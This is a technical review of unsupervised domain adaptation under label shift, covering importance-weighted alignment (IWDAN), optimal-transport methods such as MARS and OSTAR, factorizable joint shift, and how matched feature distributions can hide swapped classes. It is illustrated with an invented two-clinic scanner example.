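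Weighted alignment still outperforms plain training with class correction when the images' appearance changes a lot. On VisDA, Office-Home and DomainNet, reweighting made plain training slightly worse. A likely reason is that the unadapted network's features violate GLS on these datasets, which makes the estimated class frequencies wrong.

But unweighted alignment with the two corrections, resampling and reweighting, did better than weighted alignment in every column. On the tumour images, plain training scored 77.0, CDAN 85.5, IWCDAN 84.3, and CDAN with both corrections 88.5. For a clinic with a different scanner, this suggests aligning the features and using both corrections to adjust for class frequencies. FixMatch, which needs no discriminator, labels lightly altered target images with the network's own predictions and trains the network to give heavily altered versions the same labels.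 It scored 73.4 on images without corrections and 74.1 with both.

### Why the weights helped so little

Garg and colleagues say that with unlimited data, weighting the losses is equivalent to applying their two corrections. They suspect that the difference in results comes from large networks and finite samples. A network with enough parameters can fit every training example whatever its weight, so after many epochs the weights hardly matter. Consistent with this, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues found that under a large label shift on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, weighting the classification loss gave about the same accuracy as not weighting it, even with the true weights.

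This explanation fits the classification loss better than the adversarial loss. The encoder and discriminator are trained against each other, so the adversarial loss doesn't go to zero on every example, and its weights should keep their effect. The ablation on digits is consistent with this, since the adversarial weights mattered most there.

Inaccurate weights may be another cause. IWDAN computes its confusion matrix on training examples, where the classifier makes fewer errors than on new data, whereas the reweighting correction uses held-out source data. Garg and colleagues also describe a classification loss that, unlike the 2020 paper's, weights each source example by w_y, so errors in the weights affect both the classification and adversarial losses in their version of IWDAN.

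The tests also differ in how they stop training, since the 2020 paper chose the stopping epoch by target accuracy. When Garg and colleagues repeated their analysis this way, accuracy rose by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data, both more than the average effect of the class weights in their benchmark. The difference on images grew with the severity of the shift. Selection by target accuracy should help DANN as well as IWDAN, so it probably doesn't explain why IWDAN's gain on VisDA was 7.3 points on the subsampled task in 2020 but averaged 0.1 points in *RLSbench*. A more likely reason is that the 2020 experiments removed images from half of the source classes, while *RLSbench* changed the target and included mild shifts in the average.

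Other papers agree that weighting source examples has limits but recommend different remedies. *Partial Domain Adaptation via Importance Sampling-based Shift Correction* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2025) argues that reweighting makes poor use of the labelled data and leaves models prone to overfitting the source. Its method generates new labelled examples from a distribution whose class frequencies are meant to equal the target's. *Class Overwhelms* (2023), which studies targets that mix several populations, balances only the source. It argues against resampling the target by predicted class, because early predictions are often wrong and keeping only confident ones may drop whole classes. Consistent with this, resampling lowered CDAN's accuracy on the satellite images in *RLSbench* from 60.8% to 57.0%.

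### Larger pretrained encoders

*RLSbench* used networks such as ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and the language model DistilBERT, some of them trained from scratch. More recent work on adaptation often starts from much larger pretrained encoders, and the choice of encoder can matter more than the choice of adaptation method. *Efficient unsupervised domain adaptation via self-supervised vision transformer and synergistic cross-domain alignment* (2024) compares average accuracy over the 12 VisDA classes. A ResNet scored 52.4% without adaptation and 57.4% with the gradient-reversal method behind DANN. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, scored 73.3% without adaptation. Adaptation still helped, since the paper's own method reached 83.2% with a transformer called DINOv2. Some classes remained hard, and the unadapted transformer recognised only 24% of trucks.

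*Contrastive Adversarial Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) claims that adversarial training also becomes less effective as encoders grow more complex, because the encoder and the discriminator are no longer evenly matched. The paper uses this claim to motivate its own add-on, so the claim is weaker evidence than a neutral benchmark would be.

CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, can classify images from class names without any source labels. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025), a survey, describes methods that adapt CLIP by learning its prompts, and others that align features with new divergence losses or with a discriminator between image and language components. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (2026) adapts a source-trained model with CLIP's help. It reports higher accuracy than plain CLIP on every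 task and a 6.2% gain over a simple average of the two models' predictions. IWDAN cannot run in this source-free setting because the source data are unavailable during adaptation, which leaves no source features to weight.

These results leave open whether weighted alignment would improve a large pretrained encoder. If the encoder's features nearly satisfied GLS, reweighting its outputs would correct the class frequencies without adversarial training. If they did not, the estimated weights would be unreliable, as they probably were for plain training on VisDA. A fair test would compare IWDAN on such an encoder with reweighted plain training and the two corrections of Garg and colleagues, and would choose the stopping epoch without target labels.

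## Optimal transport, and methods that learn no representation

IWDAN computes its class weights from the confusion matrix, so they are reliable only if GLS already holds. When the second clinic's scanner hides some of the disease, the weights imply a prevalence of 22% there instead of 30%. Two later methods use distances between groups of features to handle classes that look different in the target. Another method learns no representation.

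### Moving one distribution onto another

Optimal transport is the problem of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement, measured as the share of the population moved times the distance it travels. This minimum is the Wasserstein distance. Suppose an encoder scores healthy patients 0 and diseased patients 10 at the first clinic, and the second clinic's scanner adds 3 to every score. If 50% of patients are diseased at the first clinic and 30% at the second, the optimal plan moves 50% of patients from 0 to 3, 30% from 10 to 13, and the remaining 20% from 10 to 3. The total is 1.5 + 0.9 + 1.4 = 3.8. The last group is diseased patients matched to healthy ones, the same 20% as in DANN's forced errors. If healthy patients are weighted by 1.4 and diseased patients by 0.6, every patient moves by 3 and stays in the right class.

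The Jensen-Shannon divergence between these scores is ln 2 whether the scanner adds 3 or 300, because the distributions do not overlap, so it gives the encoder no direction in which to move. The Wasserstein distance shrinks steadily as the scores approach each other. Adversarial training with this distance replaces the discriminator with a critic, a network whose output can change by at most one per unit of distance between its inputs. The Wasserstein distance is the largest gap such a network can produce between its average output on the source and on the target.

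### Matching target clusters to source classes

*Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* (Rakotomamonjy, Flamary and colleagues, 2021) introduces MARS, a three-step method that estimates the target's class frequencies without assuming that each class looks the same in both domains.

1. Divide the target features into as many clusters as there are classes, either by fitting a mixture of Gaussian clouds or by repeatedly merging nearby points. Each cluster's share of the points estimates the frequency of some class.
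2. Compute the distance between the mean of every source class and the mean of every target cluster.
3. Pair classes with clusters so that the total distance is as small as possible. This is a transport problem in which every class and every cluster has the same mass. Each class takes the share of its cluster as its target frequency.

MARS repeats the estimate every ten training iterations. In between, it trains the encoder and classifier to minimise the weighted source classification loss plus λ times the Wasserstein distance between the weighted source marginal and the target marginal. Both terms apply the class weights to the source examples, whereas the 2020 paper's classification loss only balances the source classes.

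Barring ties, optimal transport pairs the classes correctly if no other pairing has a lower total transport cost, a condition called cyclical monotonicity. It is sufficient, but not necessary, that every source class is nearer to its own target class than to any other. Suppose the first clinic's healthy patients score 0 and its diseased patients score 10, and the scanner adds 12 to every score at the second clinic. The first clinic's diseased patients are then nearer to the second clinic's healthy patients, at 12, than to its diseased ones, at 22. With squared distances, the correct pairing still has the lower total, 288 against 488. With plain distances, both pairings total 24, so the condition holds but the algorithm could return either one. If the scanner reversed the order of the two classes, squared distances would always give the wrong pairing.

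Rakotomamonjy and colleagues also claim that, under the same condition and with correct frequencies, the classes match if the Wasserstein distance between the weighted source marginal and the target marginal is zero. Their proof does not establish this, because it treats a transport problem in which each class moves as a unit, while training measures the distance between pooled patients. Suppose all diseased patients at the first clinic show an opacity and no healthy ones do. Of every 100 patients at the second clinic, 30 are diseased, 3 of whom show no opacity, and 70 are healthy, 3 of whom show one. After weighting, 30% of patients show an opacity at both clinics, so the marginals are identical. Each class is still much nearer to its counterpart than to the other class, but GLS does not hold and the classifier misclassifies 6% of the second clinic's patients.

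Their upper bound on the target error, for two classes, leaves the same gap. One term is the lowest source error of any classifier on the features, multiplied by a factor that grows when class frequencies or class distributions differ between the clinics. If the encoder separates the source classes perfectly, that error is zero, so the term is zero however large the factor is. The bound then depends on how much the probability of disease given the features differs between the clinics, and measuring that requires target labels.

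The experiments compare methods by balanced accuracy, the average of the classifier's accuracy on each class. Rakotomamonjy and colleagues also ran a version of weighted alignment with the Wasserstein distance and confusion-matrix weights. They chose settings by a form of cross-validation that needs no target labels. In a toy problem with three Gaussian classes, weighted alignment worked until the target classes moved too far from the source classes, then failed because its weights were wrong. MARS remained accurate over a wide range of class frequencies, except when the classes overlapped heavily.

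In 34 image experiments, MARS with merged clusters was best or statistically tied for best in 21, compared with 9 each for weighted alignment and DANN. Its average rank among ten methods was 2.95. Plain source training ranked third, with an average of 4.16, ahead of DANN (4.73) and weighted alignment (4.95). On three classes of VisDA, with class frequencies of 40:20:40 in the source and 20:60:20 in the target, MARS scored 91.8% and weighted alignment 78.7%. On a moderately unbalanced transfer from MNIST to USPS, weighted alignment scored 95.6% and MARS 90.4%.

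Rakotomamonjy and colleagues also labelled target images directly from a Gaussian mixture paired with the source classes. This did worse than plain source training in six of seven VisDA settings, so the clusters alone do not explain the method's results. The researchers acknowledge that fitting such mixtures can fail with many features or very unequal classes, and that they cannot check the monotonicity condition after training because it involves the target's true classes.

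### Moving the source features instead of the encoder

*Mapping conditional distributions for domain adaptation under generalized target shift* (Kirchmeyer, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement that one encoder give each class the same feature distribution in both domains. Its method, OSTAR, trains the encoder on the source and then freezes it. A second network φ learns to move source features onto target features, using one map for all classes. The classifier trains on the moved source features, with their labels and class weights, and then labels the unmoved target features. In the score example, φ would add 3 to every source score, and the classifier's threshold would move from 5 to 8. GLS is the special case in which φ leaves every feature unchanged.

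OSTAR looks for the map that moves the source classes by the smallest total squared distance while making the weighted, moved source marginal equal the target marginal. It estimates the class frequencies by applying the quadratic programme described earlier to the moved features. This is circular, because the frequencies are right only if the map is, and the map has to fit a marginal that depends on the frequencies.

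Kirchmeyer and colleagues prove that the solution is unique, matches every class and gives the true target frequencies under four conditions:

- the source classes occupy separate regions of feature space
- the best map carries each source class, as a whole, onto some target class
- the correct pairing of classes is the cheapest, as in MARS
- no target class has the feature distribution of a mixture of other classes

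Source labels are enough to check that the source classes are separate, but the other conditions involve the target's classes. Requiring whole classes to move together excludes the example above, in which 3 patients of each class in every 100 change places.

The paper also gives a bound on the target error. If m is the smallest estimated class frequency and M limits how fast the classifier's output can change with the features, then

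ε_T ≤ ε_N + (2M / m) · W + (1 / m) · L,

where ε_N is the error on the moved and weighted source, W is the Wasserstein distance between that source's marginal and the target's, and L measures the error in the estimated frequencies. With 65 equally common classes, the factor on W is 130M. The theorem lists cyclical monotonicity and positive class frequencies as its conditions. The example with 6% errors satisfies both, and all three terms are zero in it, so the bound also needs the condition that classes move as a whole.

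The table gives balanced accuracy (%) on benchmarks that Kirchmeyer and colleagues made unbalanced. They ran every method with the same network architectures, ten times each.

| Method | Digits | VisDA | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.1 | 42.5 | 74.5 | 50.6 |
| DANN | 89.9 | 47.6 | 76.1 | 50.9 |
| Weighted alignment | 93.2 | 50.7 | 77.3 | 54.9 |
| MARS, merged clusters | 93.8 | 51.9 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
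| MARS, Gaussian mixture | 91.9 | 55.0 | 80.2 | 56.6 |
| OSTAR | 88.4 | 49.1 | 76.2 | 54.6 |
| OSTAR, information maximisation | 96.7 | 58.8 | 82.6 | 59.5 |
| Alignment with true weights | 96.4 | 55.8 | 81.1 | 58.0 |

Without information maximisation, OSTAR trails weighted alignment on all four benchmarks. This extra stage makes target predictions more confident, spreads them across the classes, and retrains the encoder. With it, OSTAR beats alignment with true weights, but that alignment was run without the stage. When neither method uses it, OSTAR is 3 to 8 points behind. OSTAR's lead therefore may not show that forcing features to agree does harm, as Kirchmeyer and colleagues argue.

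The spreading penalty also pulls the average prediction towards equal class frequencies, which would be wrong at the second clinic. On VisDA and the Office benchmarks, Kirchmeyer and colleagues removed images from the source and left the target roughly balanced, so the penalty pulled predictions in the right direction. That can't fully explain the gain from the extra stage, because on digits they unbalanced the target and OSTAR still gained 8 points from it.

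### Factorizable joint shift

Every method so far aligns or moves features. The alternative starts from an assumption about the raw inputs. He, Yang and Wang (2022), in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift*, call a shift factorizable if the ratio of target to source density is a function of the input times a function of the label:

q(x, y) / p(x, y) = U(x) · V(y).

Their example is a hospital whose patients are both sicker and richer than the general population. If these two biases act independently, the ratio factorizes. Covariate shift is the case V = 1, with U(x) = q(x) / p(x), and label shift is the case U = 1, with V equal to the class weights. Tasche, drawing on an observation by Dong and others, notes that every factorizable shift is a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse.

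GLS leads to the same form if the representation z = g(x) keeps all the information x has about the label in both populations, so that p(y | x) = p(y | z) and q(y | x) = q(y | z). He et al. prove this for classes, and Tasche extends it to numerical labels.

1. Split each joint density into an input part and a label part: q(x, y) / p(x, y) = [q(x) / p(x)] · [q(y | z) / p(y | z)].
2. Apply Bayes' rule to the label part. Under GLS, q(z | y) and p(z | y) cancel, which leaves w_y · p(z) / q(z).
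3. Collect everything that depends on x into U(x) = [q(x) / p(x)] · [p(z) / q(z)]. The label factor V(y) is the class weight w_y.

For a given patient, U(x) is the same whether the patient is healthy or diseased, so it cancels from the probability of each class:

q(y | x) = w_y · p(y | x) / Σ_j w_j · p(j | x).

Suppose the first clinic's classifier gives a patient a 50% probability of disease, and the weights are 0.6 for disease and 1.4 for healthy. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.3 and 0.7, which add up to one, so the patient's probability of disease at the second clinic is 30%. Garg and colleagues applied this correction to trained networks, and its formula no longer includes the representation.

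### The EM algorithm in place of an encoder

The formula requires only the source probabilities p(y | x) and the class weights. Tasche therefore suggests that, instead of searching for a representation, one estimate the weights with the EM algorithm, which Saerens and others had used to estimate class frequencies.

1. Set every class weight to one.
2. Compute the reweighted probabilities of each target input with the formula above.
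3. Average them over all target inputs. The averages are the new target frequencies, and dividing them by the source frequencies gives the new weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates barely change.

Suppose again that 80% of diseased and 5% of healthy patients have an opacity at both clinics, and that the classifier uses only this finding. Its probability of disease is 94.1% with an opacity and 17.4% without. At the second clinic, 27.5% of patients have an opacity. The estimated prevalence there starts at 50%, falls to 38.5%, 33.4%, 31.4% and 30.6% over successive iterations, and converges to 30%.

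Suppose the inputs also include the image's noise level, which is unrelated to disease but higher at the second clinic. Label shift doesn't hold for the inputs, but GLS holds for the opacity. The noise doesn't affect p(y | x), so the algorithm still gives 30% without an encoder that removes the noise.

Tasche shows that the fit to the target inputs never gets worse from one step to the next, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another way to compare distributions. The fit may never become exact, and even an exact fit can give the wrong label distribution. In one of Tasche's examples, where the label is a number and the only input takes two values, three different starting guesses led to clearly different label distributions that all reproduced the target's inputs almost perfectly. The algorithm also requires accurate source probabilities, which Tasche calls the main challenge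 when the labels are classes.

### Testing the proposal

If the input determines the class, p(y | x) is always 0 or 1, and reweighting the classes cannot change it. He et al. prove that in this case factorizable joint shift implies GLS, and they consider GLS "quite 'safe'" for recognising digits and objects. Their own method is meant for cases where the input leaves the label uncertain. On a synthetic dataset of health and wealth, its loss was 0.626, compared with 0.772 for IWDAN, 0.765 for plain source training and 0.600 for a model trained on the target's labels. The dataset satisfies their assumption by construction, and they tested no real data.

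The theory also requires every target input to be possible in the source, which Tasche calls "a rather strong assumption". GLS does not need this. The transfer from rendered to photographed cars violates the requirement, so the source does not determine p(y | x) for a photograph. A network's probabilities for photographs are therefore extrapolations, but the EM algorithm averages them as if they were correct. This problem probably contributed to IWCDAN's large lead over reweighted plain training on VisDA in *RLSbench*, although Garg and colleagues used another estimator of the weights.

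Unlabelled inputs do not determine a factorizable shift either. Covariate shift, with V = 1 and U(x) = q(x) / p(x), can reproduce any target marginal that the source covers. He and colleagues warn that their method could collapse to this solution, and prevent it by letting U take only a few values. At the second clinic, covariate shift fits the 27.5% of patients with opacities as well as label shift does, but gives a prevalence of 38.5%. The EM algorithm avoids the ambiguity by assuming that V is the class weight, as GLS with a fully informative representation implies.

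That assumption fails if, for example, doctors refer patients with opacities to the second clinic twice as often as other patients. The shift is still factorizable, and the true prevalence there rises to 42%, but the algorithm estimates 51%. Tasche's earlier paper, *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022), shows that the factors depend only on the source distribution and the target's input and class frequencies. With two classes, a clinic that knew its prevalence could therefore recover the factors.

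An encoder may work in a new population because it drops something predictive, though Tasche argues that a representation will usually keep nearly all the information about the label, since researchers design it to avoid losing predictive power. Suppose 60% of diseased and 20% of healthy patients at the first clinic have noisy images, perhaps because the sickest patients need a portable scanner, and all images at the second clinic are noisy. Opacity has the same rates in each class as before and is unrelated to noise within a class. The EM algorithm then estimates the second clinic's prevalence at 73% if it uses both opacity and noise, but at the correct 30% if it uses opacity alone. A discriminator could tell the clinics apart by the noise, so adversarial training would push the encoder to remove it.

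Source labels can be used to detect this problem, because a classifier trained on the inputs would predict better at the first clinic than one trained on the features. They can't be used to check whether the features keep all the information about the label at the second clinic. If, only at the second clinic, older patients with an opacity were more likely to have the disease than younger ones, the estimated weights could still be right. The reweighted probability would then be correct on average for patients with an opacity but wrong for each age group, and detecting this error would require diagnoses from the second clinic.

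## How training can match the distributions while the classes are mixed up

IWDAN trains the encoder until the weighted source marginal equals the target marginal. GLS implies this equality, but the equality can also hold when GLS is false, which is called a spurious match. For example, healthy patients at the second clinic may have the features of diseased patients at the first. Neither training loss reveals a spurious match. The estimated class weights don't reveal it either, because after an exact match the estimator returns whatever weights training used.

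### Weights that confirm themselves

Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that last point as a lemma. Let w̃ be the training weights, which may be wrong. Suppose the classifier makes no errors on the source domain, and the source marginal weighted by w̃ equals the target marginal.

1. The same classifier turns features into predictions in both populations. Since the two feature distributions are equal, the prediction frequencies are equal too: μ_i = Σ C_ij · w̃_j.
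2. With no source errors, the confusion matrix C has the source class frequencies p_i on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. So μ_i = p_i · w̃_i.
3. The estimator solves μ = Cw, which now reads p_i · w_i = p_i · w̃_i. Its solution is w = w̃.

The lemma's assumptions are stronger than necessary. Step 1 gives μ = Cw̃ for any classifier, so w̃ is the only solution whenever C has an inverse, even if the classifier makes source errors. The quadratic programme also returns w̃, because w̃ fits the equations exactly and satisfies the constraints. Averaging w̃ with itself leaves it unchanged, and training is then at a fixed point.

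The earlier derivation assumed GLS and showed that the w in μ = Cw is the vector of true weights. This derivation assumes only that the distributions match, and shows that w is the vector of training weights. A user solves the same equation in both cases and cannot tell which derivation applies.

DANN uses a weight of one for every class, so the lemma implies that the estimated weights should drift towards one as the marginals match. This would explain why they moved away from the true weights late in training on the subsampled digits. They stopped short of one, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues attribute to the learning rate decaying to zero.

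IWDAN starts with weights of one, so the lemma implies that if the encoder reached an exact match in the first epoch, the weights would stay at one and the method would remain DANN. The weights can improve only while the alignment is imperfect. The risk is greater on the Office collections, where the encoder has 15 epochs to match the unweighted marginals before the weights first change.

### A complete swap

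In this invented example, the disease leaves a visible mark in the lung of every diseased patient at both clinics, and no healthy patient has the mark. The first clinic images its diseased patients on scanner A and its healthy ones on scanner B, while the second clinic does the reverse. As before, 50% of patients are diseased at the first clinic and 30% at the second.

An encoder that outputs only the scanner supports a perfect classifier at the first clinic: A means diseased and B means healthy. At the second clinic, the 70% of patients who are healthy were on scanner A, so the classifier flags 70% of patients. The confusion matrix has 0.5 twice on its diagonal, and the equations give

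w_healthy = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and w_disease = 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4.

The true weights are 1.4 and 0.6. With the wrong weights, the weighted source has 30% of patients on B and 70% on A, the same split as at the second clinic. The source error is zero and the best discriminator does no better than chance, but the classifier is wrong about every patient at the second clinic.

An encoder that outputs only the mark also has no source errors and matches the weighted marginals, but it classifies every patient correctly. The two encoders have the same losses throughout training. With weights of one, each gives a 50:50 split in the source and a 70:30 split in the target, though in opposite directions. The weight for disease then moves through 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65 towards 0.6 for the mark, and through 1.2, 1.3 and 1.35 towards 1.4 for the scanner. A plot of the second clinic's features would show two clean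 clusters in both cases. The staff's only clue that the scanner encoder is wrong would be its estimated prevalence of 70%, and they would have to know from elsewhere that this is too high.

A swap is the extreme case. If the encoder can place the second clinic's patients in either region freely, training can end at any prevalence from 0 to 100%. Every row of the table has zero source error, an exact match, and weights that agree with the estimator's output.

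| Prevalence the weights imply | Weights (healthy, disease) | Fewest errors at second clinic | Most errors at second clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8, 0.2 | 20% | 40% |
| 30% (true) | 1.4, 0.6 | 0% | 60% |
| 50% (DANN) | 1.0, 1.0 | 20% | 80% |
| 70% | 0.6, 1.4 | 40% | 100% |
| 90% | 0.2, 1.8 | 60% | 80% |

Wrong weights force errors for the same reason unweighted alignment does. The last column gives the further errors from placing the wrong patients in each region.

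### Matching with the true weights

The row for 30% shows that the problem remains even when the true weights are known. Weighted by 1.4 and 0.6, the first clinic has 70% of its patients in the healthy region and 30% in the disease region, and a match only requires the second clinic to have the same split. Suppose the encoder puts all of the second clinic's diseased patients, who are 30% of its total, in the healthy region. To keep the split, it puts healthy patients making up another 30% of the total in the disease region and the remaining 40% in the healthy region. The marginals then match exactly and the classifier flags the correct proportion of patients, 30%, but it misclassifies 60% of all patients.

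The true weights rule out a complete swap here only because the two classes differ in frequency. If all the target classes are equally common, reassigning whole classes to one another's regions leaves the marginal unchanged. For ten equally common digits, there are 3,628,799 wrong reassignments, each of which misclassifies at least two digits entirely. MNIST is close to balanced, so even IWDAN trained with the true weights could in principle end up close to one of these reassignments.

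Feeding the predictions to the discriminator doesn't help. In both invented cases the prediction depends only on the region, so the products of features and predictions match whenever the features do. Comparing the classes one by one, with predictions in place of the missing target labels, doesn't help either. The classifier flags patients at the second clinic as diseased because their features match those of the first clinic's diseased patients, so the two groups look the same.

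### Two conditions that rule out a spurious match

Tachet des Combes and colleagues give two theorems with conditions under which a match, with the true weights, does imply GLS. One assumes that the feature space divides into regions, one per class, and that each region contains the features of every member of its class in both populations. Every class must also occur in the target.

1. Under the match, Σ q_j · q(z | j) = Σ q_j · p(z | j), because w_j · p_j is the target frequency q_j.
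2. Take any part E of the region for class y. No other class has features there in either population, so the sums reduce to q_y · q(E | y) = q_y · p(E | y).
3. Dividing by q_y shows that class y gives E the same probability in both populations. Since E was any part of the region, and the region contains the whole class, GLS holds.

Source labels can show whether the source classes occupy separate regions, but checking whether the target classes occupy the same regions requires target labels. In both invented cases, the target classes don't occupy the same regions. The paper acknowledges that this clustering assumption may seem strong, but defends it as consistent with the goal of low error, since a perfect classifier exists whenever the clusters do. For a user, this argument is circular, because the theorem assumes that the features support an error-free classifier of the target, which is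 what the alignment was supposed to achieve.

The second theorem replaces separate regions with a small error. For any classifier on Z,

largest class mismatch ≤ [w_max · ε_S + ε_T + √(8 · JS)] / γ.

The class mismatch is the total variation distance between a class's feature distributions in the source and target domains. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the weighted source marginal and the target marginal, w_max is the largest class weight, and γ is the frequency of the rarest target class. The proof starts with a fixed class y and a fixed set E of feature values.

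1. The difference between p(E | y) and q(E | y) equals the difference between the weighted source share and the target share of examples that have class y and features in E, divided by q_y. Dividing by γ instead can only make it larger.
2. In the target, replacing "has class y" with "receives prediction y" changes the share by at most ε_T, since only misclassified examples can enter or leave.
3. In the weighted source, the same replacement changes the share by at most w_max · ε_S.
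4. "Receives prediction y and has features in E" describes a region of feature space. Its probabilities in the two populations differ by at most the total variation between the marginals, which is at most √(8 · JS).

In the case with 60% errors, w_max is 1.4, γ is 0.3, and ε_S and JS are zero, so the bound is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. Total variation never exceeds 1, so a bound of 2 is uninformative, and no other classifier on these features gives a smaller bound.

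The bound is also loose when the classifiers are good. With a source error of 2%, a target error of 3% and an exact match at the two clinics, it still allows the classes to differ by (0.028 + 0.03) / 0.3, about 19 points. For the divergence term to contribute no more than 0.05 before the division, the best discriminator's loss would have to be within 0.0007 of its maximum, ln 4, and the loss of an imperfectly trained discriminator would not be enough to confirm that.

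The bound is also looser than necessary when the source error is zero and the match under the true weights is exact. In that case, only source class y has features in the region where the classifier predicts y, so the target density there equals q_y · p(z | y). Target examples of class y contribute at most that much, so the source density of the class is at least its target density throughout the region. The total variation between the class's source and target distributions is therefore the share of the target class that falls outside the region, which is its target error rate. In the example, the mismatch is 100% for diseased patients and 30/70, about 43%, for healthy ones, the same as their error rates.

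The circularity is therefore exact once training has reached its goals, because measuring how far GLS fails for a class is then the same as measuring the target error for that class.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues apply their theorem to the network trained on subsampled digits with the true weights. They say its target error is close to zero, so the theorem guarantees GLS. But the error was about 3%, and each digit makes up about a tenth of MNIST, so the bound would allow a mismatch of about 30 percentage points even with no source errors and exactly matched distributions. The mismatch may well be small, but only target labels could support that claim.

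The theorem also has a use in the other direction. It implies that if the marginals match but some class looks different in the two populations, the errors cannot all be small. Luo and Ren (2024) read it in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* as a proof that matching the classes is necessary for a low combined error. For example, if one class at the clinics had a mismatch of 50 points, w_max · ε_S + ε_T would be at least 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%.

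### Published counterexamples

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives a small geometric example of a spurious match. The inputs are points in a square with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and a point is in class 1 if its second coordinate is positive. The source fills the upper left and lower right quarters, and the target fills the other two. The encoder may keep only one coordinate, and the classifier applies a threshold to that coordinate.

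Each coordinate on its own is spread evenly from −1 to 1 in both populations, so both encoders match the marginals exactly. Both also allow a classifier with no source errors, since in the source one coordinate is positive exactly when the other is negative. In the target the two coordinates always have the same sign. The classifier on the second coordinate is right about every target point, and the one on the first coordinate is wrong about every target point. (The printed text attributes the failure to the wrong coordinate.)

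The classes are equally common in both populations, so the true weights are one and weighting changes nothing. Only two encoders are available, so the failure doesn't come from an overly flexible network. The rule that assigns classes to inputs is also the same in both populations, so covariate shift holds. One classifier on the raw inputs makes no errors on either population, but the source and target errors of any classifier on the first coordinate add up to 100%. Johansson and colleagues also point out that one encoder in their example matches the populations and predicts perfectly, but that its existence doesn't ensure that training will find it. The labelled source data and unlabelled target data don't distinguish the two encoders, so no method could choose between them without a further assumption.

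Their title refers to encoders that lose information. If two populations have no inputs in common, an encoder that loses no information keeps them separate in feature space, so it cannot match rendered cars to photographed ones. Matching them requires discarding whatever distinguishes the two kinds of image, and the losses do not determine which of the remaining information indicates the class. At the clinics, an encoder that discards the mark and keeps the scanner satisfies the losses equally well as one that discards the scanner and keeps the mark.

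Johansson and colleagues propose a bound based only on whether the source covers the target, plus a separate term for lost information. In their own example, the source covers the target completely in both encodings, so coverage does not distinguish them. The encodings differ in the term for lost information, which users cannot observe.

The scanner and the first coordinate are examples of what Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, call a label-flipping feature, one whose correlation with membership in some class is positive in one population and negative in the other. The reversal doesn't have to be perfect, so the scanner would still count if 60% of diseased and 40% of healthy patients at the first clinic were on scanner A and the percentages were reversed at the second. Wu, Chen and colleagues consider alignment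 of the unweighted marginals and say there is no practical way to check whether it has found truly invariant features. They add that nobody knows how the 2020 GLS algorithms could reliably find such features.

Luo and Ren, who approach the problem through general bounds, show that under label shift no encoder can match both the unweighted marginals and each class's feature distribution, provided that no class's distribution is a combination of the others. If the class distributions matched, the marginals would differ by Σ (p_j − q_j) · p(z | j), which is zero only if the class frequencies are equal. By the same argument, if GLS holds and the class distributions are independent in this sense, only the true weights can produce a match. A match under wrong weights is therefore always spurious, although a match under the true weights may be spurious too.

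Their upper bound on the difference between the weighted source error and the target error has two terms:

- the total variation between the weighted source class frequencies and the target class frequencies
- the class mismatch, averaged over the classes

They multiply the sum by two, but the factor is unnecessary for error rates, because an error is an event, and an event's probabilities under two distributions differ by at most their total variation distance. In the case with 60% errors, the frequencies agree and the average mismatch is 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 43% = 60%, which equals the gap between the two errors. The bound does not include the divergence between the feature marginals, which the adversarial loss measures, so lowering that divergence helps only if the class mismatch also falls.

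In the same example, the probability of each class given the features differs between the clinics. In the healthy region, no patients are diseased at the first clinic, but 43% are at the second. In the disease region, everyone is diseased at the first clinic and everyone is healthy at the second. Luo and Ren also prove that the average disagreement between these probabilities, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is at least the average divergence between the class distributions when the two populations count equally. Here both averages are 0.33. So a classifier can transfer its labelling rule exactly only if the class distributions match.

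### Why the weights improved in practice

These examples show what can happen, but IWDAN's weights moved closer to the true ones throughout training on the subsampled digits. Tachet des Combes and colleagues offer a second lemma as a partial explanation. Suppose again that the classifier makes no source errors. For a class y, consider three shares of the target:

- w̃_y · p_y, the share the classifier would assign to y under an exact match with the current weights
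- q_y, the true share of the class
- μ_y, the share the classifier actually assigns to y

If μ_y lies between the other two shares, the new estimate is at least as close to the true weight as w̃_y is. This is because the estimate is μ_y / p_y when there are no source errors, and dividing all three shares by p_y puts the estimate between w̃_y and the true weight.

In the first epoch of the clinic example, an exact match would make the classifier flag 50% of the second clinic's patients, while the true share with the disease is 30%. If it flags 40%, the estimated weight for disease is 0.8, which is closer to the true 0.6 than the initial weight of 1 is. Averaging the estimate with the initial weight gives 0.9. If the flagged share were halfway between the share implied by the current weight and the true share in every epoch, the error in the implied prevalence would shrink by a quarter each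 time, from 20 points to about one point after ten epochs.

Together with the earlier lemma, this suggests that while the alignment is incomplete, the weights move towards their true values because the network classifies some target examples correctly. Once the weighted marginals match, the weights would stop moving, even if they are still wrong. Tachet des Combes and colleagues think this could explain why IWDAN's weights levelled off before reaching the true values.

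They note that the condition assumes predictions lie between those of a successfully adapted model and those of a model with matched marginals, so it presupposes that adaptation has partly succeeded. In their experiments, it held for most classes, but not for all early in training, when one class usually dominates the predictions. They also write that the success of domain adaptation remains an open problem.

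The lemma is weaker than the caveats suggest. Its condition involves q_y, so checking it requires target labels. The scanner encoder violates the condition at the start, because it flags 70% of the second clinic's patients when the interval is 30% to 50%. The weight for disease then moves from 1 towards 1.4. At 1.4 the interval is 30% to 70%, so the condition holds, with the flagged share at the upper edge. Even then, the lemma guarantees only that the estimate will not get worse. It also concerns only class frequencies, so the weights can be correct and the condition can hold for both classes even in the case with 60% errors.

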